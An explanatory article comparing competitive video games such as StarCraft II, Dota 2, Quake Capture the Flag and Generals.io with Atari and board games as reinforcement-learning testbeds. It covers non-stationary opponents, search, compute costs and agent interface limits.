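# Competitive video games as testbeds for reinforcement learning, compared with Atari games and board games

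## What a game testbed is and what a second player changes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trying actions and collecting rewards. Researchers have long used games to develop and compare such programs, and a game used this way is called a testbed. The best-known testbeds are single-player Atari games and board games such as Go. Competitive video games, in which players or teams try to beat each other in real time, are a newer group that includes StarCraft II, Dota 2 and the Capture the Flag mode of Quake III Arena. Most of them are larger than board games, which makes experiments considerably more expensive. They also change the learning problem, because the opponent may be learning too and the learner often cannot see what the opponent has or is about to do.

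### How an agent learns from reward

The learning program, or agent, works in a loop. It receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets back a reward, which is a single number, along with the next observation. One play of the game from start to finish is an episode. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into actions. In current work, that rule is usually a neural network that takes in the observation and outputs a probability for each available action. Nobody tells the network which action was right. In a chess example from *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, and the agent has to work out from that number which of its moves were good.

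The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards over an episode. More exactly, it tries to maximise the average of that sum, since chance makes episodes differ. Researchers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, so that the return from the present step onwards is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ can be read in two equivalent ways. Either the agent gives less weight to distant rewards, or the episode has a probability of 1 − γ of ending after any given step. In long games, small differences in γ have large effects. If a win is worth 1, a win 500 steps ahead is worth less than 0.007 now with γ = 0.99, and about 0.61 with γ = 0.999. Albrecht and colleagues treat the discount factor as part of the problem statement, not as a setting to tune. The arithmetic supports this, since an agent with γ = 0.99 has almost no reason to care about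 a result 500 steps away.

To improve, the agent needs some idea of how well it is doing before the episode ends. It can get this from a value estimate, which forecasts the return from a given situation if the agent keeps following its current policy. The agent can also forecast the return if it takes a particular action first and then follows that policy. Subtracting the first forecast from the second gives the advantage, which measures how much better or worse that action is than the agent's usual play.

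In a policy-gradient method, the agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy. If an action led to more reward than the value estimate, the method adjusts the network to make that action slightly more probable in that situation, and if it led to less, slightly less probable. The agent then plays a fresh batch, because the calculation is valid only for games that the current policy produced. One widely used version, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how far a single update can move the policy. All of this assumes that the games just played are a fair guide to the next ones.

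### Why games, and which ones

A reinforcement learner needs an environment, a set of actions and a reward. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* that a video game supplies all three. The rules settle who won, so success is clearly defined. A simulator can run many copies of a game at once without drawing any graphics, and an agent can lose a million times without harming anyone. People already play these games, often for a living, which gives researchers a standard of performance that outsiders understand and few laboratory tasks have. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that Go was thought to be safe from machines for at least another decade when a program beat one of its top professionals.

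In the Atari game Space Invaders, the player moves a gun along the bottom of the screen and scores points by shooting rows of descending aliens. The aliens follow a program that does not learn, so the agent's ten-thousandth episode runs under the same conditions as its first. A game or suite with one learner and a fixed environment is a single-agent benchmark. This label depends on how researchers use the game, not on the console it came from. In experiments in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two learners faced each other in two-player Atari games, so those games were not single-agent benchmarks there.

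In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Both see the whole board, and each sees the other's move before replying.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent to play Generals.io, a competitive strategy video game on a grid of at most 23 by 23 cells. Each player raises an army, spreads across the map and tries to capture the other's base, called the "general". In the browser version, a turn lasts half a second whether or not a player has chosen a move, and the game resolves both players' moves at the same time. Players see only the cells they own and the cells next to those.

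In the 1990s, TD-Gammon learned backgammon by self-play, meaning it played against itself. In 2013, a neural network learned to play Atari games from only the pixels on the screen. DeepMind's AlphaGo studied human games and then played itself, and in March 2016 it beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one. AlphaZero followed in 2017 and mastered Go, chess and shogi by self-play alone. Among competitive video games, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II in 2019, and OpenAI Five, a team of five agents, defeated the world champions at Dota 2. By 2026, Straka and colleagues needed only seven days on four graphics processors to train their Generals.io agent, which beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

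Three terms from game theory help distinguish these families of games. One is zero-sum, which describes a game where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the two rewards always add up to zero. Go is zero-sum, and so is a two-player match of Generals.io in which the winner gets +1 and the loser gets −1. The term doesn't apply to a single-player Atari game because there is no second player to gain or lose.

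A game has imperfect information when each player sees only part of its state. Go has perfect information because both players see the whole board. In strategy games, the hidden part is called the fog of war, and players have to infer it. Generals.io shows each side's total land and army on a scoreboard, so a player can tell that the opponent has stopped expanding and is saving up troops, but not where those troops are.

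Moves are simultaneous when each player must commit before seeing what the other has chosen. Straka and colleagues count this as a source of imperfect information separate from the fog of war. In a real-time game, whether moves are simultaneous depends partly on how fast the players can react. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) presents a testbed built from a stripped-down fighting game. When its agents could respond to each frame without delay, play became purely reactive, whereas an agent with a delay must predict its opponent's moves.

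### One learner, then two

The standard model of a single-agent benchmark is the Markov decision process. It consists of:

- a set of states s, some of which end the episode, and a rule for drawing the first one;
- a set of actions a;
- a reward function R(s, a);
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ comes next after action a in state s.

"Markov" means that once the current state and action are known, earlier states and actions don't help predict what comes next. The agent starts without knowing R or T and may never model them explicitly, but it learns from the states and rewards they produce.

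A Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, extends the Markov decision process to several players. Each player has its own actions and reward function, and both the rewards and the next state depend on everyone's actions. For two players with actions a and b, the reward and transition functions become R₁(s, a, b), R₂(s, a, b) and T(s′ | s, a, b). In a zero-sum game, R₂ = −R₁. Games with imperfect information also need an observation function, which determines what each player sees. A good policy must then use the history of observations, not just the latest one. The Generals.io agent, for instance, keeps a record of the enemy base's location after spotting it.

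Now take the seat of player 1 and write the opponent's policy as π₂(b | s), the probability that the opponent plays b in state s. Player 1 does not control b. From that seat, b is simply one more source of chance, and averaging over it gives

T̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

R̃(s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b | s) · R₁(s, a, b)

These have the form of an ordinary Markov decision process, with one player and one action. Albrecht and colleagues give the first equation, for any number of opponents, in their account of independent learning, where each agent applies a single-agent method and ignores the others. T and R₁ on the right-hand side are the rules of the game and stay constant. But π₂ appears in both sums and changes each time the opponent learns something, so the transition and reward functions that player 1 faces also change, which is called non-stationarity.

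According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), if the opponents are not learning, the environment is Markovian and single-agent methods suffice. Strictly, the opponent's fixed rule must also depend only on the current state. So as a learning problem, a fighting game against its built-in computer opponent can be more like Space Invaders than like the same fighting game against another learner.

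### Three fighting moves

Fighting games make the effect easy to calculate because many use a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. In the manual for *Dead or Alive 6*, the publisher Koei Tecmo describes a triangle in which strikes beat throws, throws beat holds, and holds, which catch and counter a blow, beat strikes. In a simplified version, attack beats throw, throw beats block, and block beats attack. Both players choose at once, and each scores +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 if they choose the same move.

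Suppose the opponent blocks 60% of the time, throws 30% and attacks 10%. A throw beats a block, draws with another throw and loses to an attack, so on average it is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = +0.5. Against a second opponent, who attacks 60% of the time, throws 30% and blocks 10%, the same throw is worth 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5.

| Learner's move | Against the opponent who mostly blocks | Against the opponent who mostly attacks |
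|---|---|---|
| Throw | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Attack | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Block | −0.2 | +0.3 |

The rules are the same in both columns. Only π₂ differs, and with it R̃: the best move has become the worst.

The transition function changes in the same way. If the game also moved the loser of each exchange to the corner of the arena, a throw would put the opponent there 60% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, while the learner's chance of landing there would rise from 10% to 60%.

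The two opponents could be one opponent at two stages of training. An agent that meets the blocker for long enough will settle on a value estimate near +0.5 for throwing, and one trained with a policy-gradient method will throw more and more often. Frequent throws beat blocking, so an opponent that learns will block less and attack more. The agent's estimate is then wrong by a whole point, which is the difference between a draw and a win. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same sequence in rock-paper-scissors: one agent leans towards paper, the other learns scissors, and the first must change again. This process can repeat in a cycle, which is one reason the choice of training opponents matters so much.

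*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy and the game stay the same. In an Atari game, a sustained fall in average return during training usually means that the agent has got worse, but in a competitive game it may mean only that the opponent has got better.

A Go program that trains against itself also faces an opponent who keeps changing. But because players alternate and nothing is hidden, every Go position has a best move that stays best however well the opponent replies, so training has a fixed target even as the opponent changes. The three-move game has no such move. Against any fixed opponent, one of the three is at least as good as the others, and a Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that makes one definite choice in each state. Yet a player who therefore always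 throws will lose every round to an opponent who notices. McDonald and colleagues write that players of fighting games in general have to learn mixed strategies, which means choosing at random with the right frequencies. Here the right frequencies are one third each. Every reply to that mixture has an expected value of zero, so when both players use it, neither can gain by deviating alone, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

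Albrecht and colleagues point out that an agent's value estimates depend on its own later actions, which change as it learns, so the quantity it is estimating shifts even in a single-player game like Space Invaders. A second learner makes the environment change too, and most guarantees that a single-agent method will converge no longer hold. Researchers have recovered some guarantees for restricted cases; two of the methods Albrecht and colleagues discuss have proofs only for one-shot games with two players and two actions each.

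Training against an opponent that is also learning has worked better in practice than theory guarantees. In one of the book's examples, two agents learning rock-paper-scissors keep adjusting to each other's policies for many episodes, but eventually play each move one third of the time. Straka and colleagues trained their Generals.io agent only against its current copy, the most direct form of the problem. Their one precaution against the shifting opponent was a term in the training objective that rewards varied choices, to keep the policy from narrowing too early to a few strategies. No theorem guarantees that such training will converge in a game of that size, and the evidence that it worked is the agent's record against people.

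## Choosing between Atari, a board game and a competitive video game

The choice of game depends first on the research question. Testing on Space Invaders cannot show whether a learning method copes with an opponent that adapts, because the aliens never do. StarCraft II is an unnecessary expense if the question is only whether a network can learn from pixels. After the research question, the choice depends on six properties of each game: how long an episode lasts, how many actions the agent can choose from, how much it observes, what is hidden from it, whether an opponent can adapt to it, and how much a training run costs.

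Most of the figures come from the teams that trained agents on these games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five and compares Dota 2, where two teams of five heroes attack each other's bases, with chess and Go. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) covers the training of DeepMind's agents for Quake Capture the Flag, where each team tries to carry the other's flag home. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) gives the numbers for AlphaStar. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) gives the usual settings for Atari.

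| Game | Episode length | Choices per decision | Size of observation | Hidden from the agent | Adapting opponent | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, single-player | Varies by game | Up to 18 | 28,224 pixel values (four grey 84 × 84 images) | Little | No | 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor |
| Chess | About 80 moves | About 35 | About 1,000 values | Nothing | Yes | Deep Blue (1997) had no neural network to train |
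| Go | About 150 moves | About 250 | About 6,000 values | Nothing | Yes | AlphaGo: 1/25 of OpenAI Five's training time, 1/20 of its model size |
| Quake Capture the Flag | 4,500 actions per player | 540 | 21,168 pixel values (one colour 84 × 84 image) | Everything outside the player's own view | Yes | 30 agents, two billion steps each |
| Dota 2 | About 20,000 steps | 8,000 to 80,000 | About 16,000 values | The map away from the team's own units and buildings | Yes | 770 petaflop/s-days |
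| StarCraft II | Thousands of actions | About 10²⁶ | List of visible units, plus an overview map | Enemy units that the player's own units cannot see | Yes | 12 agents, each on 32 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) for 44 days |
| Generals.io | About 730 turns | Up to 4,761 | Up to 20,102 values (38 per cell) | The map beyond the player's own cells and their neighbours | Yes | Seven days on four graphics processors |

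The game lengths are not directly comparable. The chess and Go figures count both players' moves, and one Go move can decide who wins a whole corner of the board. A Dota 2 step lasts four frames, about an eighth of a second, so most steps matter very little on their own. To play well, an agent has to combine thousands of these small choices into a plan.

The action counts are not directly comparable either. The counts for chess and Go include only legal moves. The Generals.io figure multiplies the 529 cells of the largest map by nine possible orders, although a player can give orders only to cells it owns. The StarCraft II count depends on the interface as well as the game. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, estimated about 10⁸ possible actions in their research environment, where an agent selects and clicks roughly as a person does. An AlphaStar action also specifies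 which of the agent's units should carry out the order and when the agent will next look at the game, bringing the count to about 10²⁶.

Observation size hardly distinguishes the three kinds of game. An Atari agent takes in more numbers at each step than OpenAI Five did, because Atari agents usually see raw pixels while OpenAI Five received ready-made data such as each unit's health and position. Competitive video games stand out for their longer episodes, larger choice of actions and hidden information.

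### Why Go programs can search ahead

A Go program can try moves out before it plays one. The rules of Go supply a forward model, meaning a function that takes a position and a move and returns the next position exactly. With a forward model, a program can proceed as follows:

1. List the legal moves and play each one on a copy of the board.
2. For each new position, list the opponent's replies and play those too, and continue for several moves.
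3. Score the final positions with an evaluation function, which estimates how good a position is.
4. Work backwards from those scores, assuming that each player picks whatever is best for that player.

Minimax search assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose the opponent has two replies to move A, which leave the program with a 90% or a 20% chance of winning, and two replies to move B, which leave it with a 60% or a 50% chance. Move A is then worth 20% and move B is worth 50%, so the program plays B. Plaat traces the combination of search and evaluation to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue used this combination to beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

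No program can search every possible game of chess or Go. With 35 options at each of 80 moves, chess has about 10¹²³ possible games, and the same calculation for Go gives about 10³⁶⁰. Minimax played Go badly. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, did much better by sampling lines of play and leaving some moves out. It samples more often from moves that have turned out well so far and averages the results. AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks that learned to evaluate positions and suggest moves worth examining. In AlphaZero, the network also learned from the search by training to predict the moves that the search selected.

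None of the agents in the last four rows of the table searched ahead in this way. Three separate obstacles make such search difficult.

One obstacle to using search in Dota 2 is the complexity of its rules. Berner and colleagues put the game logic at hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The game engine could serve as a forward model, but a searching agent would have to copy a running match and play it forward many times within an eighth of a second. During training, OpenAI ran its matches at about half normal speed because its machines could then run slightly more than twice as many at once. That leaves little computing capacity for simulating thousands of matches for every decision.

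Simultaneous moves cause a different problem, which would remain even with a perfect and instant simulator. In the three-move fighting game, if a minimax search treats the agent as moving first, every move has a reply that beats it, so the search values them all at −1 and cannot choose between them. If the search treats the agent as moving second, the agent can always pick a winning reply, so the search values the game at +1. The true value is 0, which the agent can guarantee only by playing the three moves with equal probability. A correct search would have to find the right probabilities for its moves at every position, which requires a value for each pair of moves. In Generals.io, two players with up to 4,761 possible orders each can produce up to 22.7 million pairs in a single turn.

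Hidden information makes search harder because the full state of the game is unknown. A Go program can search from the position on the board, but in Generals.io the location of the enemy base and the number of troops gathering beside it are hidden. A program would have to search from every arrangement that fits what it has seen and weigh each by its likelihood, which depends on how the opponent plays. Poker programs have managed this kind of search, helped by the fact that two hidden cards allow only 1,326 combinations, far fewer than the possible arrangements of a map under fog.

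Generals.io is useful here because it lacks the first obstacle but has the other two. Its rules fit on a page and involve no chance once the map is drawn, yet Straka and colleagues trained an agent that does not search. Its network has to infer the hidden part of the map as it chooses a move. They found an attention head in the network that seems to track the enemy base. After the two sides had met but before the base came into view, the head attended most strongly to the correct 3 × 3 block of cells on 32% of turns, against 1.6% for a random guess. This correlation does not prove that the agent relies on the head, but it suggests that the head does some of what a search would otherwise do.

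These obstacles are a reason to prefer Go for studying planning, since Go doesn't depend on reflexes, eyesight or luck. If a program loses, it judged a position badly or did not look far enough ahead, and an experimenter can tell which by giving the same network more search and seeing whether it improves. No comparable test exists for OpenAI Five.

### What Atari still offers

An Atari score measures one policy against a program that is the same in every laboratory. In a competitive game, the win rate depends on who the opponents were, so researchers need ratings.

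The games are also varied. Castro counts around 60, which differ in difficulty, in how often they give rewards and in how much happens on the screen. Professional designers with no stake in the research built them to entertain people. This protects against experimenter bias, because a researcher who designs a test for a new method can easily favor that method without meaning to.

Atari games also take little compute to run, and recent software has made them faster. The Arcade Learning Environment, which most researchers use to run the games, emulates the console on ordinary processors and then passes the results to the graphics processor where the network learns. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds et al., 2026) rewrites at least 45 of the games so that the game and the learner run together on one graphics processor. An agent that learns from pixels with PPO now completes 100 million steps in under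 an hour, and one that receives the positions of objects instead takes less than 17 minutes. On a set of 15 games, every game ran at a million steps a second or more, while the fastest version of the original environment reached at most 360,000 on two large server processors.

The rewritten games are not exact copies, and Delfosse and colleagues do not expect a policy trained on one version to work on the other. They instead compared learning curves, which followed similar paths and ended at scores of the same order of magnitude. That is close enough to compare learning methods within the new suite, but not to treat new scores as interchangeable with old ones.

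Many researchers regard Atari as finished. The standard experiment is 200 million frames, about 38 days of play at 60 frames a second (Castro gives this as 38 hours, but it works out to days). Agents now beat the human reference score even when limited to less than two hours of practice. Castro accepts that the suite has little left to offer researchers who only want a higher score, but argues that it remains useful for finding out why a method works. It helps that the games are familiar, because reviewers know what results on Breakout or Pong ought to look like.

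Some Atari games are still hard for standard methods. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent must explore many rooms and rewards are rare, while in Skiing, rewards arrive late. Researchers also use Atari games to study how much a result depends on tuning. Castro compared two well-known algorithms, DQN and its successor Rainbow, and found that their ranking can change sharply with the choice of games. Others use the games to detect agents that have learned a shortcut instead of the game. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on unmodified games and found that scores usually fell after small changes, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo.

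Even on the standard Atari suite, scores are comparable only when the settings match. Some widely used software ends a training episode when the player loses a life, while other software waits until the game is over. Castro shows that this choice alone can have a large effect on an agent's score.

### What competitive video games cost

The case for Dota 2, StarCraft II and Capture the Flag is that they combine difficulties an agent can avoid in Atari and board games. An agent has to plan over thousands of steps, guess at what it cannot see and face opponents who change their play. Each difficulty makes the others worse. In an example from AlphaStar's designers, an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. To discover that aircraft are better, it would have to construct the right buildings in the right order over thousands of steps and then learn to fly the aircraft, losing more games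 while it learned. Random trial and error will almost never get that far, so AlphaStar began by imitating human games.

The combination of long games, fog of war and many possible actions also makes failure hard to interpret. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues found in 2017 that standard agents made no significant progress on the full game of StarCraft II, but they could not tell from this result alone which of the three was the cause. They had therefore built seven mini-games, small maps that each exercise a few skills, and the same agents played these at about the level of a novice.

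The first large projects used a lot of computation. OpenAI Five used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second for a whole day, so the total is about 6.7 × 10²² operations. Training took 180 days, spread over ten months because of restarts, and at its peak used 1,536 graphics processors just to update the network. AlphaStar trained 12 agents on 32 chips each for 44 days, which is almost 17,000 chip-days. Each of the 30 Capture the Flag agents played about 450,000 five-minute matches, a little over four years of continuous play, with 1,920 matches running in parallel.

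The 2026 Generals.io agent needed 28 processor-days. A large part of the saving in computation comes from the simulator, which Straka and colleagues wrote to run entirely on a graphics processor. On a single graphics processor, it reached 42.8 million frames (turns of a match) a second, or more than 58,000 matches a second at 730 turns each. An earlier simulator for the same game reached 8,800 frames a second on a 64-thread processor. The new figure is for players that move at random. Training runs slower because a network has to choose every move, which takes far longer than updating the board.

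The ratio of the two projects' computing requirements doesn't measure progress, because the units differ, the 2026 hardware is much faster, and Generals.io is a much smaller game. Straka and colleagues chose it partly because one graphics processor can train an agent for it. Nobody has shown that a week on four processors would now be enough to train a strong Dota 2 agent. The Generals.io result does show that researchers can study long matches, hidden information and adapting opponents together without an industrial budget.

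A testbed that needs less compute also makes it easier to learn which parts of a system matter, because researchers can run more ablations, in which they train the system again without a given part. Berner and colleagues write that they could not practically investigate their whole design, so they settled many details, including some large ones, by preliminary tests or historical accident. AlphaStar's team did run ablations, but only on one map, with one of the game's three races, and with much shorter training. Straka and colleagues were able to train four variants of their agent from five random starting points each, for 24 hours per run. They found that training only on the most informative moves left the agent 150 to 250 rating points stronger after a day. A single run of each variant could have misled them, since one of the five runs with the setting they eventually used ended low.

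Commercial games require extra engineering work that isn't counted in processor-days. The rules of Go stay fixed, but Valve, the company behind Dota 2, kept changing its game while OpenAI was training, and released one new version shortly before the match with the world champions. OpenAI's engineers modified the trained network more than twenty times to keep it working as the game and their own code changed. They also simplified the game by supporting only 17 of its 117 heroes and removing some items.

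### Cheaper games with an opponent

Several testbeds fall between these families, adding an opponent without the other complications of a competitive video game. The simplest is Atari with a second player. In 2015, the standard Atari software accepted actions from only one player, so *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) modified it to accept actions from two players and return rewards to each. The paper excluded games such as Breakout in which players take turns, because the two agents would hardly affect each other.

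*Multiplayer Support for the Arcade Learning Environment* (Black, Terry and Santos, 2020) provides a general tool for multiplayer Atari games, with 24 games. Some, such as Boxing and Tennis, are zero-sum. Others are mixed, such as Joust, where both players can score by destroying computer-controlled enemies, or one can score by attacking the other. Some games had to be changed before an agent could learn from them. In Tennis, a player could stall forever by refusing to serve, so the tool makes a player who stalls for several hundred frames lose.

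They then trained one agent per game by self-play and tested it against an opponent that moved at random. The Boxing agent learned to back away from punches and to push its opponent against the wall. In Joust and Wizard of Wor, the trained agents scored worse than an agent that acted at random. Black and colleagues suggest that in such mixed games two agents may concentrate on fighting each other, become cautious and both score less. Beating a random opponent is weak evidence that an agent is strong, but the two failures show that a method that works in Boxing can do worse than random play in a game that also rewards cooperation.

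Multiplayer Atari also lets an experimenter change one thing at a time. The tank game Combat, for example, has two modes that differ only in whether the tanks stay visible or appear only when they fire or run into something. Comparing the two modes shows the effect of hidden information alone. Neither StarCraft II nor Go offers such a clean comparison.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC; Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) reduces StarCraft II to combat. Each of its 14 scenarios has two small armies and no buildings or economy. A separate agent controls each unit on the learning side. It sees only what lies within a fixed distance and chooses among 7 to 70 actions, depending on the scenario. One run takes 8 to 16 hours on a consumer graphics card, so testing one method properly, with five runs on each scenario, takes 23 to 47 days of graphics card time.

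The opposing army in SMAC follows a script supplied with StarCraft II, which does not learn. An agent's teammates do learn, so their behaviour changes during training. SMAC therefore tests cooperation, and a high win rate is not evidence that a method can handle an adapting enemy. The script is also predictable. Ellis and colleagues later showed that two leading algorithms did about as well when their agents could observe only their own identity and the time. Agents can win under those conditions by memorising a sequence of moves.

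In *StarCraft+*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced SMAC's scripted opponent with a second learning team. They ran eight algorithms against one another in seven scenarios with equal armies, and trained for 10 million steps instead of SMAC's usual 2 million. Many algorithms win almost every battle against the scripted opponent, but against each other their win rates rose and fell throughout training. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because two opponents cannot both win nearly every game. The more telling result is that no algorithm was best in every scenario. For most of training, DOP led in four scenarios and QMIX, the clear overall winner in SMAC's original tests, led in two.

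Fighting games, such as those in the benchmark FightLadder, are another option in this range, with short matches and one character on each side.

### Matching the question to the game

- If the question is whether a change to a learning algorithm helps a single learner, use Atari. Run it on many games with several random starts, and report the games one by one, since an average over a convenient subset can reverse the ranking.
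- To find out how much looking ahead adds to a trained network, use Go or chess, and vary the amount of search while keeping the network the same.
- For the effect of a learning opponent on its own, two-player Atari games such as Boxing are enough. Combat then shows what happens when the opponent can also hide.
- SMAC suits questions about whether separately controlled units learn to work together. If the claim is that the team can beat opponents who adapt, the paired battles of *StarCraft+* are the better test.
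- For long matches, fog and adapting opponents at once, Generals.io is the practical choice for a university group, because it leaves enough budget to repeat runs and remove parts.
- Capture the Flag adds a three-dimensional world that the agent must find its way around from pixels. It also tests play with teammates. Generals.io has a two-against-two mode as well, but Straka and colleagues trained their agent only for one-against-one matches.
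- Dota 2 and StarCraft II are worth their price when the question is whether a method holds up in a game of that size, against professionals who have spent years on it. The experimenter will probably get one full run, and should plan the smaller experiments that explain it before starting.

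## Deciding what the agent sees, does and how fast it reacts

An interface is the code that connects a game to the network playing it. It determines what the agent observes, which actions it can choose and how soon those actions take effect. In Go, the interface hardly matters because players see the whole board, have minutes to think and gain no advantage from physical speed. When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a member of its team placed the program's stones on the board without affecting the contest.

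The interface can change an agent's score in Atari games. Most experiments use frame skipping, in which the agent chooses an action on every fourth frame and the emulator repeats it in between. This gives 15 decisions a second instead of 60, which reduces the computation needed for training and puts fewer decisions between an action and its reward. But the aliens' shots in Space Invaders blink, and an agent that looks only at every fourth frame may never see them.

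The other common setting repeats actions at random. The console has no randomness, so the same joystick movements always produce the same game, and an agent could memorise a winning sequence without using the screen. To prevent this, many experimenters have the emulator ignore the agent's new choice a quarter of the time and repeat the previous action instead. Neither setting can be unfair to an opponent, because there isn't one, but scores obtained under different settings are not comparable.

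When an agent plays people in real time, its interface can determine who wins. A person has to notice an enemy, move a hand and click. Vinyals and colleagues point out that StarCraft's designers built the game around such limits, so removing them changes the game. Some games limit how fast anyone can act. Generals.io, for example, accepts one order from each player per half-second turn, or at most 120 a minute. Quake, Dota 2 and StarCraft II have no such limit, so the researchers had to choose one.

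| | Quake agents | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The player's own view, 84 × 84 pixels | About 16,000 values from the game's data | A list of units and an overview map, with full detail only inside a movable camera |
| Time between decisions | 67 ms | 133 ms | 370 ms on average, chosen by the agent |
| Delay before acting | None added at first, 267 ms in a later version | 217 ms on average | About 110 ms |
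| Limit on action rate | One action per decision | One action per decision | 22 non-duplicate actions in five seconds |
| Scripted parts | None | Item purchases, ability upgrades, inventory, courier | None |

### Pixels or data arrays

An agent that sees only pixels cannot know more than the screen shows, but its network must learn to interpret images as well as to play. To help with this, Jaderberg and colleagues gave their Quake agents extra training tasks, such as predicting the next reward. The agents also saw a coarser picture than a person does, which may explain why they were weaker at long range. Players "tag" an opponent by hitting them with a disc, which sends them back to base. Long-range tags made up 17% of people's tags but only 0.5% of the agents'.

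Berner and colleagues gave OpenAI Five data arrays instead of screen images because they wanted to study strategy, not vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have needed many times more computing. The agent received 43 basic values for each of up to 189 units, including position, attack damage and recent health. Using arrays meant the researchers had to decide what a human player could know, and they tried to include only that information. However, a person has to move the view and open menus to collect it, while the agent received all of it at every step. Berner and colleagues did not think this distorted the comparison with people much.

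AlphaStar's results suggest that restricting an agent to a camera view can matter. Its final version read a list of units, but for enemy units outside the camera the list gave little more than owner and position, omitting the unit's type. Moving the camera counted as an action. In a test of agents trained only to imitate human games, the camera reduced the win rate against the game's built-in Elite opponent from 96% to 87%. Even with the camera, the list included facts that people must infer or remember, such as a visible enemy's armour upgrades.

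### A smaller set of actions

A Quake player can turn by any angle, but Jaderberg and colleagues gave their agents only two turning speeds in each direction and one speed for looking up or down. Including the option of not turning, an agent has five horizontal choices and three vertical ones. It also has three choices for sidestepping, three for moving forwards or backwards, and two each for tagging and jumping, which gives 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 540 possible actions. An agent can explore 540 actions far more easily than a continuous range, but its aim is coarser.

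OpenAI Five chose a main action, such as attacking or casting a spell, and then up to three details: which unit to target, where to aim and which of the next four frames to act on. Multiplying the number of options for each choice gives 1,837,080 combinations. Hand-written filters removed main actions that were impossible at the time, such as a spell that was still recharging. The team also gave teleporting its own output for choosing a target. Teleporting is rare and serves a different purpose from attacking, so a shared output would have learned mostly from attacks.

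### How often the agent acts and how late

The three delays in the table do not measure the same thing. OpenAI Five's 217 ms is the average time between a change in the game and the agent's earliest response to it. AlphaStar's 110 ms covers only the network connection and the computation after the agent has looked at the game. It leaves out the wait between looks, which the agent sets in advance and which averages 370 ms but sometimes lasts several seconds. If an attack starts just after a look, the agent won't notice it until the next look, and then needs another 110 ms to respond.

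An agent that reacts slowly could still gain an advantage by issuing hundreds of orders once it starts, which an action-rate limit prevents. AlphaStar was limited to 22 actions in five seconds, or 264 a minute. StarCraft II counts actions differently. By its count, AlphaStar averaged 200 to 259 actions a minute in its online games, depending on which of the three races it played, while human players averaged 234 to 317.

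Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under tighter and looser limits on how fast they could act. Tighter limits made the agents weaker, as expected, but so did looser ones. They suggest that a faster agent may spend its training perfecting its control of units in battle and learn fewer strategies. If so, a rate limit can improve learning as well as make matches fairer.

### Leaving some decisions to a script

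Hand-written rules, rather than the network, made some of OpenAI Five's decisions in a match. They chose which items a hero bought, which abilities it improved and which items it kept ready for use. They also controlled the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes. During training, the team randomly varied the items and abilities so that the agent would not depend on one fixed plan.

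Most of these scripts remained from the start of the project, when the network controlled only a few actions. When given control of another action, the network could quickly learn never to use it, and so never discover the few situations where it helps. When the team gave the network control of "buyback", which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero immediately, the network at first used buyback worse than the script had. Because the heroes on both sides were now misusing buyback, the agent adapted its whole strategy to those games and its overall skill fell sharply. To avoid this, the team introduced new actions in a small share of training games and raised the share gradually.

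A script does not necessarily make a match unfair, and Berner and colleagues believed that OpenAI Five could have become stronger without its scripts. But because a script handled purchases, a win by OpenAI Five shows that the network learned to fight and manoeuvre, but not that it learned what to buy.

### The dispute over AlphaStar's first version

In December 2018, an early AlphaStar won ten games out of ten against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. This version had no camera and could read everything visible to its side at once. DeepMind capped it at 600 actions a minute over any five seconds and 300 over any full minute. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on the matches, gives averages of 280 actions a minute for the agent, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, which made the agent look slow.

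Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, compared the players' fastest five seconds in AlphaStar's second game against MaNa. AlphaStar averaged 495 actions a minute in that span, and MaNa averaged 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, where its actions moved units and picked targets with perfect accuracy.

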